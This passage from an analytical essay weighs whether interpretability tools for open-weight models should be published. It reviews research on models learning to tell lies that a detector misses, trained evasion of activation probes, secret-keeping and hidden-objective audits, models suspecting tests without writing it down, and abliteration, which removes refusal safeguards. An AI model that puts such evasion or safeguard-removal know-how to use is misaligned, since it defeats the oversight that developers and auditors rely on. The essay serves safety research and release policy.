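Results are less consistent across other models. According to the 2024 post *saes usually transfer between base and chat models*, base SAEs worked surprisingly well on the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B but failed on the first Gemma 2B. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* reports the same split for narrower fine-tuning, with SAEs degrading badly on a Gemma 2B tuned for coding and much less on a Mistral 7B tuned for mathematics. Both the model and the task differ, so it is hard to say which caused the damage.

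Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated the effect of new text from the effect of new weights. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and measured the share of variance their reconstructions left unexplained. Giving the base model chat text instead of web text raised this share by about 5%. Switching to the chat model's weights added another 2% to 3%. The Qwen models showed almost no loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in their original training data.

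Judged by reconstruction, a base dictionary survives chat training rather well, but the set of active features can still change a lot. Galichin and colleagues looked at the tokens where the base and chat activations differed most, which made up 13% to 17% of all tokens, depending on depth. For each token, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either. The result ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, so at least half of these features were active in only one model.

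They call this feature drift, and argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate and creates few new ones. Their main example is refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They listed the 64 features that respond most selectively to harmful requests in the chat model and did the same for the base model. Only five features appeared on both lists. Interventions confirmed that the chat model's features help cause its refusals. Someone who used the base model to choose which features to monitor would therefore have missed most of the relevant ones in the chat model.

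Earlier experiments on artificial tasks suggest the same. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them. A little more training can bring the old capability back, so someone who fine-tunes a model for an unrelated purpose can remove its safety behaviour without intending to.

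*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reports the most worrying measurements for users of public SAEs, though they come from a small model. Chopra fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and analyzed the results with the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs made for that version. This is closer to the situation on a model hub than the base-to-chat tests are, because most people who share checkpoints start from a chat model. The table gives the average cosine similarity between activations before and after training, and between the matching lists of SAE features. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

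| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | SAE features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | SAE features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference (2,000 examples) | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics (2,000) | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests (2,000) | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools (50) | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

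The sparsity rule explains how a small change in the activations can produce such a large change in the features. The four-feature dictionary from the invoice example keeps the two strongest features. For the activation (2, 1, 0), the raw strengths are 2, 1, 0 and 1.2, so the first and fourth features stay on. If fine-tuning changes the activation to (2, 1.3, 0), the strengths become 2, 1.3, 0 and 1.2, and the second feature, "agreeing with the user", replaces the fourth. The cosine similarity is 0.99 between the two activations but only 0.72 between the two lists of features. In the Gemma SAEs, a feature near its threshold can switch on or off in the same way.

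A similarity of 0.96 is also a bigger change than it looks, because two vectors of equal length with that similarity differ by about 28% of their length. However, Chopra measured averages over all features and did not test any particular detector. A detector that relies on a few strong features could survive fine-tuning much better than the last column suggests.

Dictionaries trained before fine-tuning remain useful when nobody is hiding the change. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* studied Llama and Qwen models that had become broadly malicious after training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice. SAEs trained before that fine-tuning still picked out the features it had strengthened, including ones for villains and gaslighting. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe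 a similar comparison at OpenAI, which starts from the features whose activity differs most before and after a bad fine-tune. Anthropic reported in 2024 that simple probes could detect when "sleeper agents", models deliberately given a backdoor that had appeared safe in training, were about to misbehave. Those models had learned to get through safety training, which is a different task from evading a probe.

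When a dictionary no longer fits a fine-tuned model, adapting it takes far less data than training a new one. In the 2024 post on Mistral 7B, a base SAE adapted with 5 million chat activations was competitive with a chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, 160 times as much data.

### Why a miss is weak evidence of evasion

A checkpoint that passes a hub's public probe and later lies to customers may have passed by accident, not because its uploader trained it to. In an invented example, 1,000 uploaded models lie. The uploaders of 980 have never thought about the probe, and it misses 30% of these models because their weights have changed or their lies are of an unfamiliar kind. The other 20 come from people who practised evading the probe, and it misses 90% of those. That makes 294 accidental misses and 18 deliberate ones, so only about 6% of the misses come from evasion.

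Accidental misses happen whether or not anyone has published the probe, so they belong in P_withheld. A hub that relies on a probe fitted to the parent model may reduce misses more by refitting the probe than by keeping it secret.

Mathematics gives a reason to expect some of these misses. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) proved that if two models give identical output scores for every input, then, under standard assumptions, a single invertible linear map turns the last-layer activations of one into those of the other. Both sets of activations contain the same information, but possibly in different coordinates. A probe fitted to the first model therefore has an exact counterpart in the second, but with different weights, and the original weights may measure the wrong thing there.

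Fine-tuning changes a model's outputs, so the exact theorem doesn't apply to a checkpoint and its parent, but Lee and Kondor proved an approximate version for models whose outputs nearly agree. In an experiment, they aligned the activations of Qwen 7B and Mistral 7B and transferred safety detectors from one to the other without labelled examples for the second. If this works between unrelated families, an inspector has a fair chance of transferring a probe from a parent model to its fine-tuned descendant.

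An inspector whose old probe misses a lie can therefore fit or carry over a new one. If the new probe finds the lie, the information has moved within the activations, either by accident or by design. Evidence of intent has to come from another source, such as the training records.

### Rewarding answers that pass a lie detector

Developers sometimes use a lie detector during training to decide which answers to reward, hoping to make the model more honest. But the model may instead learn to tell only the lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave set up a large experiment to find out when each outcome occurs.

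The experiment modelled a hypothetical company with two kinds of labeller. Expensive labellers check the facts and prefer true answers, while cheap ones prefer a pleasing lie unless something alerts them to it. The company pays for expensive labels on 5% of its data and trains a linear probe on them. The probe then screens the rest, and an expensive labeller reviews whatever it flags.

The researchers built DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 examples. Each has a briefing, a user's question, a true answer and a deceptive one. In one example, the briefing for an entertainment app's assistant mentions that a faulty filter had recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The true answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if the briefing directly contradicts it, which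 avoids arguments about half-truths.

An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a true answer 1 and a detected lie −1. Cundy and Gleave used these values to simulate the labellers' choices, so that a labeller preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time and seldom preferred a detected one. Consider a model that lies without knowing which lies the probe will catch. If t is the true positive rate, its average score is

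t × (−1) + (1 − t) × 2 = 2 − 3t

Honesty earns a reward of 1, and lying indiscriminately earns a higher average reward only when the probe catches fewer than a third of lies. If the probe catches 70%, lying indiscriminately earns an average of −0.1. A model that mostly lies after training with such a probe must have learned which lies the probe misses.

Cundy and Gleave mainly trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which lied on 22% of the test questions before training. In one run, training with a probe that caught 95% of lies reduced that rate to 8%. In another run, with a probe that caught 57%, the rate rose to 93%. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with human judges in 91% of cases.

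### What kept the models honest

The probe's accuracy had the clearest effect. Both runs used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from how they score. Lying jumped to over 85% once the probe's true positive rate, the share of lies it caught, fell below about 70% to 75%. When the probe caught more than 90% of lies, models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters all ended up mostly honest.

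Setting a detector to catch more lies also makes it raise more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave's probe caught about 68% of lies at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and about 91% at 1%. To catch more than 99%, it had to flag over 10% of the true answers. In their main set-up, a false alarm only wastes an expensive labeller's time. They also tried a version that penalised every flagged answer without a second check. Early results suggested that lying rose again when the detector flagged many true answers.

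Cundy and Gleave suggest that a detector's accuracy matters partly because a good detector leaves few examples of successful lies to learn from. GRPO needs a reward model, a second network that learns to predict the labellers' preferences. If nearly every lie in the data is caught, the reward model cannot learn what distinguishes the undetected ones. When they used a more capable reward model, training required a better detector to produce an honest model. They doubt that this explains the whole jump in lying, because lying rose much faster than the reward model's ability to recognise undetected lies.

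Exploration also made a large difference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. The model never writes its own answers during training, so it can't try out lies and find out which ones score well. With DPO, the lying rate stayed below 25% at realistic true positive rates, and was 15% in a run with a probe that caught 82% of lies. The rate rose gradually as the detector got worse.

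The third influence was a limit on how far the model could drift. In GRPO, the model maximises

J = R − β × D_KL(π ‖ π₀)

where R is the reward, π is the model in training and π₀ is a reference model. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities for the next token have moved apart, and β sets the price of moving. The reference here was mostly honest. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying down towards zero, while with a weak one about 90% of answers were lies that the probe missed. The penalty mattered much less with a probe that caught about 90%. The successful lies also became formulaic as the penalty shrank, which a person reading a few dozen answers would probably notice.

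Cundy and Gleave therefore advise developers to use detectors with a true positive rate above 90%, prefer training methods with little exploration, keep the model close to an honest reference, and keep another detector out of training as a check. Whoever runs the training makes these choices, so a developer or fine-tuning service can follow the advice, but a hostile owner of the weights has no reason to.

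These results are limited evidence about inspecting checkpoints, because the probe always read the activations of the original Llama as it processed the trained model's answers. Training could change the wording of those answers, but not the original model's activations on a given text. The models that got past the probe therefore did so only through wording. An owner who also controls the activations that an inspector reads has more ways to evade a probe.

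An inspector who has the parent model could use the same design as a safeguard, by feeding it the checkpoint's answers and running the probe on the parent, whose weights the uploader never touched. This works for DolusChat because the briefing contains the facts, so the parent model can detect answers that contradict them. It would probably fail for a lie about something that only the checkpoint had learned.

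The deceptive models' probe scores still contained some evidence of deception. Nearly all the answers from the model that lied 93% of the time scored below the probe's threshold, but many scored well above typical honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but caused more false alarms.

### Deliberate evasion

In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, evasion was an unwanted side effect of training for something else. Other researchers have caused it deliberately to test how far detectors can be trusted. In *Neural Chameleons*, McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues (2025) trained open-weight models that evaded activation detectors, including some fitted only after the training had ended, though stronger detectors were harder to evade. A LessWrong post, *defeating introspection adapters and why threat models*, reports that an owner of the weights can defeat a tool calibrated on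 an earlier checkpoint without changing the model's behaviour.

Fitting a new probe therefore does not guarantee that an inspector will catch an owner determined to evade detection, although it remains the obvious remedy for accidental drift. The results also weaken the case for keeping detectors secret, because a model trained to evade a detector its owner built may also evade a private one. Training against a public detector may carry over to private ones too.

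The LessWrong post grew out of a disagreement about who the adversary is. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) had trained a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model state what it learned in fine-tuning. It worked on models fine-tuned in very different ways, including some whose makers had encrypted harmful training data to hide it. Shenoy told the post's writers that the team had in mind a fine-tuning service, where the attack doesn't apply because customers have no direct access to the weights. The writers had been thinking of a firm that adopts a checkpoint from an untrusted supplier. The post recommends that every auditing paper state what the adversary can change, when they can change it and what they know about the audit. A claim that a tool is robust has no fixed meaning without these details.

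### No direct test of publication

The models trained in these experiments were small by current standards, with up to 8 billion parameters in Cundy and Gleave's work and about 9 billion in that of McGuinness and colleagues. Cundy and Gleave give reasons why larger models could turn out either more or less honest. Their probe's AUROC rose from 0.981 on a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.995 on one with 70 billion, and training with a better detector tends to produce more honest models. But a larger reward model may need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses. Developers of reasoning models also tend to use weaker penalties on drift than the ones that kept Llama honest.

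The tasks were also artificial. In DolusChat, every lie contradicts a fact printed a few lines above it, and the probe's training examples come from the same source as the test questions. A checkpoint built to mislead customers might leave out a fact or stress the wrong one, and might do so only on subjects the inspector didn't think to test. Yoo and Skapars's results suggest that probes would do worse on such cases even before anyone tried to evade them. Results from DolusChat can't establish how much a real evader would gain from training against the probe.

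None of these studies compares a published tool with a withheld one. Cundy and Gleave come closest. They scored their trained models with the probe and threshold used in training, and again with one fixed, fairly strict threshold. The models were very likely to evade the training detector, but those trained with weaker detectors were caught more often at the fixed threshold. This suggests that knowing a detector's exact settings helps with evasion. However, both detectors were versions of the same probe, and nobody had to build a substitute for a withheld one.

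In a direct test, researchers would give one group of fine-tuners the inspector's tool, leave another group to build their own, and count how many checkpoints from each group pass. To distinguish a pass rate of 30% from one of 50%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, they would need about 90 checkpoints in each group. Distinguishing 48% from 50% would take almost 10,000 in each group. An experiment of moderate size could therefore show whether publishing the tool makes a large difference, but it could not rule out a small one.

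## What published tools have made possible

A successful audit counts as a benefit of publication only if the auditor needed published work, whether a trained tool, such as an SAE suite, or only the written method for building one. The difference matters for release decisions because a laboratory can publish the method and withhold the trained files.

The clearest evidence comes from models with a planted secret, because the researchers know the right answer and can count how often an auditor finds it.

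### Secrets planted in open models

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, fine-tuned open-weight models to know something, act on it and deny knowing it. They deliberately chose models that already had public SAEs. Two of their three settings use Gemma 2 9B. In one, a word game, the model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. In the other, it answers as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) while insisting that it has no information about the user's gender. In the third setting, Llama 3.3 70B follows an instruction in its prompt but won't reveal it. The instruction is written in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits.

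The auditor was a smaller language model. It received one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of one tool, and had to guess the secret. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the encoded instruction. A baseline auditor received only the exchange.

With the logit lens, the auditor received the most probable tokens at a middle layer. SAEs needed an extra step, because many active features concern grammar or other routine matters. Cywiński and colleagues ranked each feature f by

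score(f) = (average activation of f on the chosen tokens) × log(1/d_f)

where d_f is the share of tokens in ordinary text on which the feature is active. A feature with an average activation of 3 that is active on one token in 10,000 scores 3 × 9.2 = 27.6. A stronger feature, with an average of 5, that is active on half of all tokens scores only 5 × 0.69 = 3.5.

On ordinary questions, both the logit lens and the SAEs raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. When the researchers applied the same tools to the original models, which had no secrets, the auditor did no better than the baseline, except in the Base64 setting, where the original Llama could already decode a little. So the tools were detecting something that fine-tuning had added. Lists of tokens helped more than written descriptions of SAE features, probably because the descriptions were too broad for such specific secrets.

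Text-only methods did better still. On questions that asked directly for the secret, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time in the gender and Base64 settings when the researchers wrote the opening words of the model's answer or had the model write the user's side of the conversation. The lens and the SAEs also beat the baseline in those two settings, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without drawing on its secret, which leaves little to read in the activations. In the word game, almost nothing worked on direct questions until the researchers combined methods, for example by also asking for the word in another language.

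Only the SAE results depended on published files, since the logit lens needs none and the most successful methods don't read activations at all. But the published SAEs let a team based partly at universities test dictionaries on a 70-billion-parameter model, which it might not have attempted if it had needed to train them itself. The team then released its secret-keeping models and code, so anyone with a new tool can try it on the same secrets. Those models may be as useful as another set of SAEs for measuring progress.

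### A hidden aim in a closed model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLAs on a harder task, auditing a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score answers in training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes and avoided advising people to see a doctor. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded if it discovered what these habits had in common, which was that the model had learned about them as documented errors of reward models.

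Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) but no access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of audits, compared with less than 3% for agents without an NLA. If audits succeed independently, ten audits have a 75% chance of at least one success at a 13% success rate, and a 26% chance at 3%. The auditor would still have to work out which of the ten reports, if any, was right.

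When an agent succeeded, it typically got the model to show a habit, ran the NLA over the answer, and found text describing the habit as a known reward-model bias. The SAEs did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the habits. The NLAs helped agents only with finding that connection, and agents with NLAs did not find significantly more habits. When agents could search the pretraining text, which contained the fake study, a plain search worked well and the NLA gave no further benefit.

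The grading may have favoured the NLAs a little. An earlier rubric gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so the researchers added a clause to credit it. They then checked the automatic grader against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand. The change seems reasonable, but it makes the scores hard to compare with those from earlier audits of the same model.

This benchmark used no published tools, since the model, the NLA and the SAEs were all inside Anthropic. It is also weak evidence for the value of downloading a trained NLA. The researchers initialized the NLA as a copy of the misaligned model, so it already held some knowledge of the fake study. An NLA published for a parent model would lack whatever later fine-tuning added. The choice of layer also mattered. An NLA trained just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model bias, while NLAs trained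 two-thirds of the way through named individual habits but never their common cause. Someone auditing an unfamiliar checkpoint might therefore gain more from the published training code than from a trained NLA fixed to one model and one layer.

Outsiders have begun to test how far NLAs can be trusted. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B that altered the model-written guesses used to start NLA training. The NLAs tolerated some irrelevant statements in these guesses. But one that started from entirely implausible guesses rebuilt activations almost as accurately as the others, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible, so good reconstruction does not guarantee that the text is true. The researchers needed the training recipe, not just a finished NLA, because they had to train new NLAs from different starting texts. Neuronpedia reports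 that an outsider's NLA for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters works surprisingly well for simple concepts, though the site's staff could not get it to show the model planning a rhyme.

### Comparing a checkpoint with its parent

Someone inspecting a fine-tuned open-weight model can usually download its parent and compare the two. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that this can reveal a lot about the fine-tuning. They subtracted the parent's activations from the fine-tuned model's and translated the difference into tokens. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences, and "cat" was among the top tokens.

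This needs only the two sets of weights and a way of turning activations into words, not a published reading tool. An inspector could look at individual neurons in the same way, since these are units inside the model's layers and need no separately trained dictionary. On the simple grammatical task of matching verbs to their subjects, about a hundred neurons are enough to control what a model does.

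However, Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting to a small, repetitive training set, which pushes every activation in the same direction. Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed the traces. The researchers warn that narrowly trained models may be poor substitutes for models that acquire a behaviour through broader training.

Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem. For an early draft, they trained the word-game and gender models only on the secret, and the lens and SAEs looked unrealistically effective. They then added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data, and the results described above come from those retrained models. Any audit of a model with a planted secret could have the same flaw, so high success rates deserve suspicion unless the researchers mixed in other data.

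### The Jacobian lens from July to October

The Jacobian lens is a recent example of people quickly improving a published method. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* appeared on July 6, 2026. Anthropic had sent a draft to several outside experts, including Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He and two junior researchers used the draft to replicate the work, and their replication appeared in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

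They fitted a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B on 25 prompts of 128 tokens. A coding agent that had the paper did most of this fairly well, though Nanda recommends checking such work. The lens detected concepts in multilingual text and misspelled words, and changing those concepts changed the model's answers as expected. When they told Qwen to think about something while writing about something else, the effect was moderate. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda attributes to possible mistakes or to Qwen being weaker than Claude.

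One finding in Claude did not hold in Qwen. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model could work out "France" first and then "Paris". In Claude, swapping out "France" in the middle layers changed the answer more effectively than swapping out "Paris", which suggests that Claude used the country as an intermediate step. In Qwen, swapping the final answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that the model represents "France" and "Paris" in closely related ways. So a lens can show a plausible intermediate step that the model doesn't use.

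In the replication, the lens also showed Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean" on lines whose genre or meaning was unclear, such as crossword clues and the openings of poems. Qwen's vocabulary stores each of these phrases as a single token, so the lens can detect them. When the researchers steered Qwen away from these tokens, it was more likely to miss a joke. Given the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the steered model praised eggs as a healthy breakfast. The evidence is preliminary, with two prompts for each kind of ambiguity, but this new finding depended on studying a model that Anthropic's own researchers had not used.

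Two improved versions had appeared by October. One, the R-lens, is meant to improve the lens's noisy results in early layers. It replaces the ordinary derivatives in the lens's backward passes with layerwise relevance propagation, an older technique that divides the credit for an output among the units that contributed to it.

The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe, adopts this change and also alters the averaging. The original lens gives every token position equal weight, although some positions contribute very noisy measurements. For J++, the researchers sort the activations at each layer into clusters, fit a separate matrix J_c to each cluster c, and combine them:

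J++ = Σ_c w_c J_c

The original method in effect sets each weight w_c to the cluster's share of the positions. J++ learns the weights instead, and in practice they mostly remove the clusters that give poor readouts. As an invented example, suppose three clusters hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the positions, and their estimates of one matrix entry are 1.0, 1.2 and −6.0. The original method gives 0.6 + 0.36 − 0.6 = 0.36, while dropping the noisy third cluster gives 0.96/0.9, or about 1.07. J++ also filters out tokens that keep appearing in readouts for no good reason. The result is still one matrix per layer, so people can use it wherever they used the old lens.

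Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that J++ shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. They give no figure for the improvement and ask readers to treat their update like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Ayonrinde developed J++ in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and Lindsey is an author of the original paper, so J++ is not purely an outside improvement.

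This line of work depended on the published method and hardly at all on published matrices. Nanda's team fitted its own lens before the release. Nobody could have derived the J++ lens from Anthropic's files, because averaging the measurements into one matrix makes the clusters impossible to separate. Published matrices do offer convenience and a standard for comparison. Neuronpedia added lenses for ten more models within days of the launch, so people who would never have fitted one could try one in a browser.

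It is less clear how much the lens helps an auditor. Anthropic's researchers gave it to an automated auditing agent, and in some cases the lens worked moderately better than SAEs and about as well as NLAs. It was much worse for explaining why a model had switched languages or cheated on a task. Nanda suggests that cheating may be hard to express in a single token. He expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them, because it will miss some things and raise false alarms about others.

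### Have the dictionaries earned their cost?

SAE suites are so hard to rebuild that publishing them should matter more than publishing other tools, but their results in practical use have been mixed. Google DeepMind found that plain linear probes beat SAEs at recognising harmful requests. In the online discussion of these results, a member of the team said that other attempts to use SAEs had also failed, including one to make a model forget selected knowledge. The researcher thought most of the remaining successes were in discovery, where researchers use an SAE to generate hypotheses that nobody had thought of.

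One commenter objected that the comparison with probes was unfair. A probe learns from labelled examples of the exact concept being tested, while an SAE learns without labels and loses some information when it reconstructs an activation. Marks thinks SAEs should be most useful when suitable labels don't exist. He gives the example of a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies and relies partly on their gender. A researcher can look through the SAE's features and remove those for gender without collecting labelled data about gender. But deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, and Marks says this made him less confident that the method would succeed on harder cases.

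By December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards practical problems on which they can measure progress, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. SAEs can still help with such work. Dupre la Tour and Mossing, for example, used them to search for the causes of misaligned answers, a kind of discovery that the sceptics also consider promising.

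A more basic doubt is whether SAE features correspond to anything the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activations whose true features they knew. The activations were built from 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others, as in real models. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them, including the JumpReLU type that Google DeepMind prefers, recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The TopK type, which the Qwen Team uses, recovered 43%.

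An auditor looking for deception is probably looking for a rare feature, and if real SAEs behave like these, rare features are the most likely to be missing.

Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B to compare ordinary SAEs with versions that had some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has learned meaningful features, the random versions should score far worse. The table shows the main scores.

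| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The closest baseline was only partly random. It let each feature direction move during training as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. At that limit, 0.8² = 64% of a direction's squared length lies along its random start, and training determines the other 36%. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions entirely, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58. Training therefore does achieve something, but the standard scores barely reflect how much. The researchers call their results a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

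They also trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens, while Google DeepMind used 8 to 32 times as many for each SAE in Gemma Scope. Longer training might move the directions further from their starting points. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one data-centre graphics card. Published SAEs could not have replaced these, because the comparison required control over training from the first step.

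Published dictionaries have mattered more for studies that test the dictionaries themselves. Chopra's measurements of fine-tuned Gemma models and Cundy and Gleave's comparison of SAE features with a plain probe both relied on SAEs that other people had trained. Both found important limits to what the SAEs can do, and inspectors need to know those limits before they trust a public SAE. But the audits with the highest success rates did not depend on SAEs, which weakens the claim that withholding them would have greatly hindered auditors so far.

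### When written reasoning reveals less

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can check this text, called the chain of thought, for bad intentions without reading any activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on December 3, Anthropic's interpretability team says it is focusing more on immediate safety work partly because the chain of thought is becoming less useful for this purpose. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported a similar decline between two of its own models, with GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that the need for tools that read activations directly has become more urgent.

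Nanda explains why this might happen as models grow. A model can do only a limited number of sequential steps while producing one token, so on hard problems it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A more capable model can do more steps per token, so it may no longer write down the ones a monitor would flag.

NLAs provide some evidence of thoughts that models don't write down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to read the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript, looking for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned the suspicion in writing. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, 26% of transcripts showed these signs, compared with less than 1% of real conversations whose users had allowed Anthropic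 to train on them. Making the test questions more realistic tended to reduce the share of transcripts with signs of suspicion.

These percentages are useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't measure how strongly the model believes anything. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, suspicion showed up less often in the NLA's output than in the model's written reasoning, apparently because the 50 randomly chosen tokens seldom included the relevant passage. An auditor who read the NLA's output instead of the chain of thought would have missed suspicions that the model had stated openly.

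All the models in Lindsey's argument are closed, and no public lens or SAE fits them. The argument therefore supports developing better reading tools, but it supports publishing them only if work on open models improves the tools that companies use on their own models. This may already be happening with the Jacobian lens. Anthropic's researchers developed the method on Claude, Nanda's team tested it on Qwen, and Nanda wrote that the results justified building a version to audit Gemini. To build it, he needs the published method and Google's access to Gemini's weights, and a lens fitted to Qwen would not help.

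## What happened when comparable findings and detectors became public

Laboratory experiments show that evasion is possible, but not how many people would attempt it. Findings and detectors that have been public for some time are better evidence of that. The closest case is abliteration, because it also began with researchers studying the activations of open-weight models.

### One direction for refusal

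In April 2024, the blog post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* reported that a chat model's refusals depend largely on one direction in its residual stream. The full paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), followed in June and tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the direction from a model's activations made it answer harmful requests it would normally refuse, while adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B responded to a question about how yoga benefits physical health by saying that the information could be dangerous.

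Someone with the weights can make the erasure permanent, and the model loses very little else. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 79.9% before and 79.8% after. Accuracy fell consistently only on TruthfulQA, whose questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

Describing refusal as a single direction was a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them has much the same effect on how often a model refuses.

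Arditi and colleagues considered whether to publish at all. People already knew that a little fine-tuning on harmful examples removes a model's refusals, and developers had released the base versions of these models, which had no safety training to remove. The new method was simpler and needed less than $5 of compute for a 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers granted that it "marginally lowers the bar" but didn't think it substantially changed the risk of releasing open models. They also hoped that evidence of how fragile the safeguards were would influence decisions about releasing more powerful models. Their view of the marginal risk assumed that P_withheld was already close to P_published.

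### How abliteration spread

A supervisor of the project later added a retrospective to the blog post. The supervisor had assumed that anyone who wanted a model without refusals would fine-tune one, and that a single such person could supply everybody else. The supervisor wrote "I was wrong on that one" and said there was real demand. By then Hugging Face had about 5,000 models with "abliterated" in their names, three of them with more than 100,000 downloads each. The supervisor guesses that abliteration caught on because it was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning and because other people wrote good libraries and tutorials for it.

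The supervisor still believes that open models without refusals would have been available either way, and that the paper mattered most for research. It has more than 400 citations and drew many people into interpretability.

Counts of uncensored models partly support this view. According to *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), the number of new uncensored models on Hugging Face grew from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025, so the growth began a year before the blog post. A later census, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and includes every method of removing safety training, not only abliteration. It lists 3,471 original models and 8,164 compressed copies that other people made to run on ordinary computers.

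The sharpest rise came 19 months after the blog post. Producers released about 89 original models a month until November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. 10a Labs attributes much of the increase to a program, released around then, that reduced abliteration to a single command. By early 2026 the program accounted for 54% of new originals. If that share held throughout, people were still making roughly 155 models a month by other means, so demand was rising anyway. But the number of producers grew from about 640 to more than 1,055 only after the program had made the method easy to use.

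Something similar could happen with reading tools. Someone could write a program that trains any checkpoint against a published lens with one command. That program would reach many more people than the lens itself, and the decision to write it would be separate from the researchers' decision to publish the lens.

Nobody has been able to reverse the spread. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One of them has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models persist elsewhere. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site had more than 6,500 uncensored models in July 2026. In October, Hugging Face removed one that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking, but left similar ones in place.

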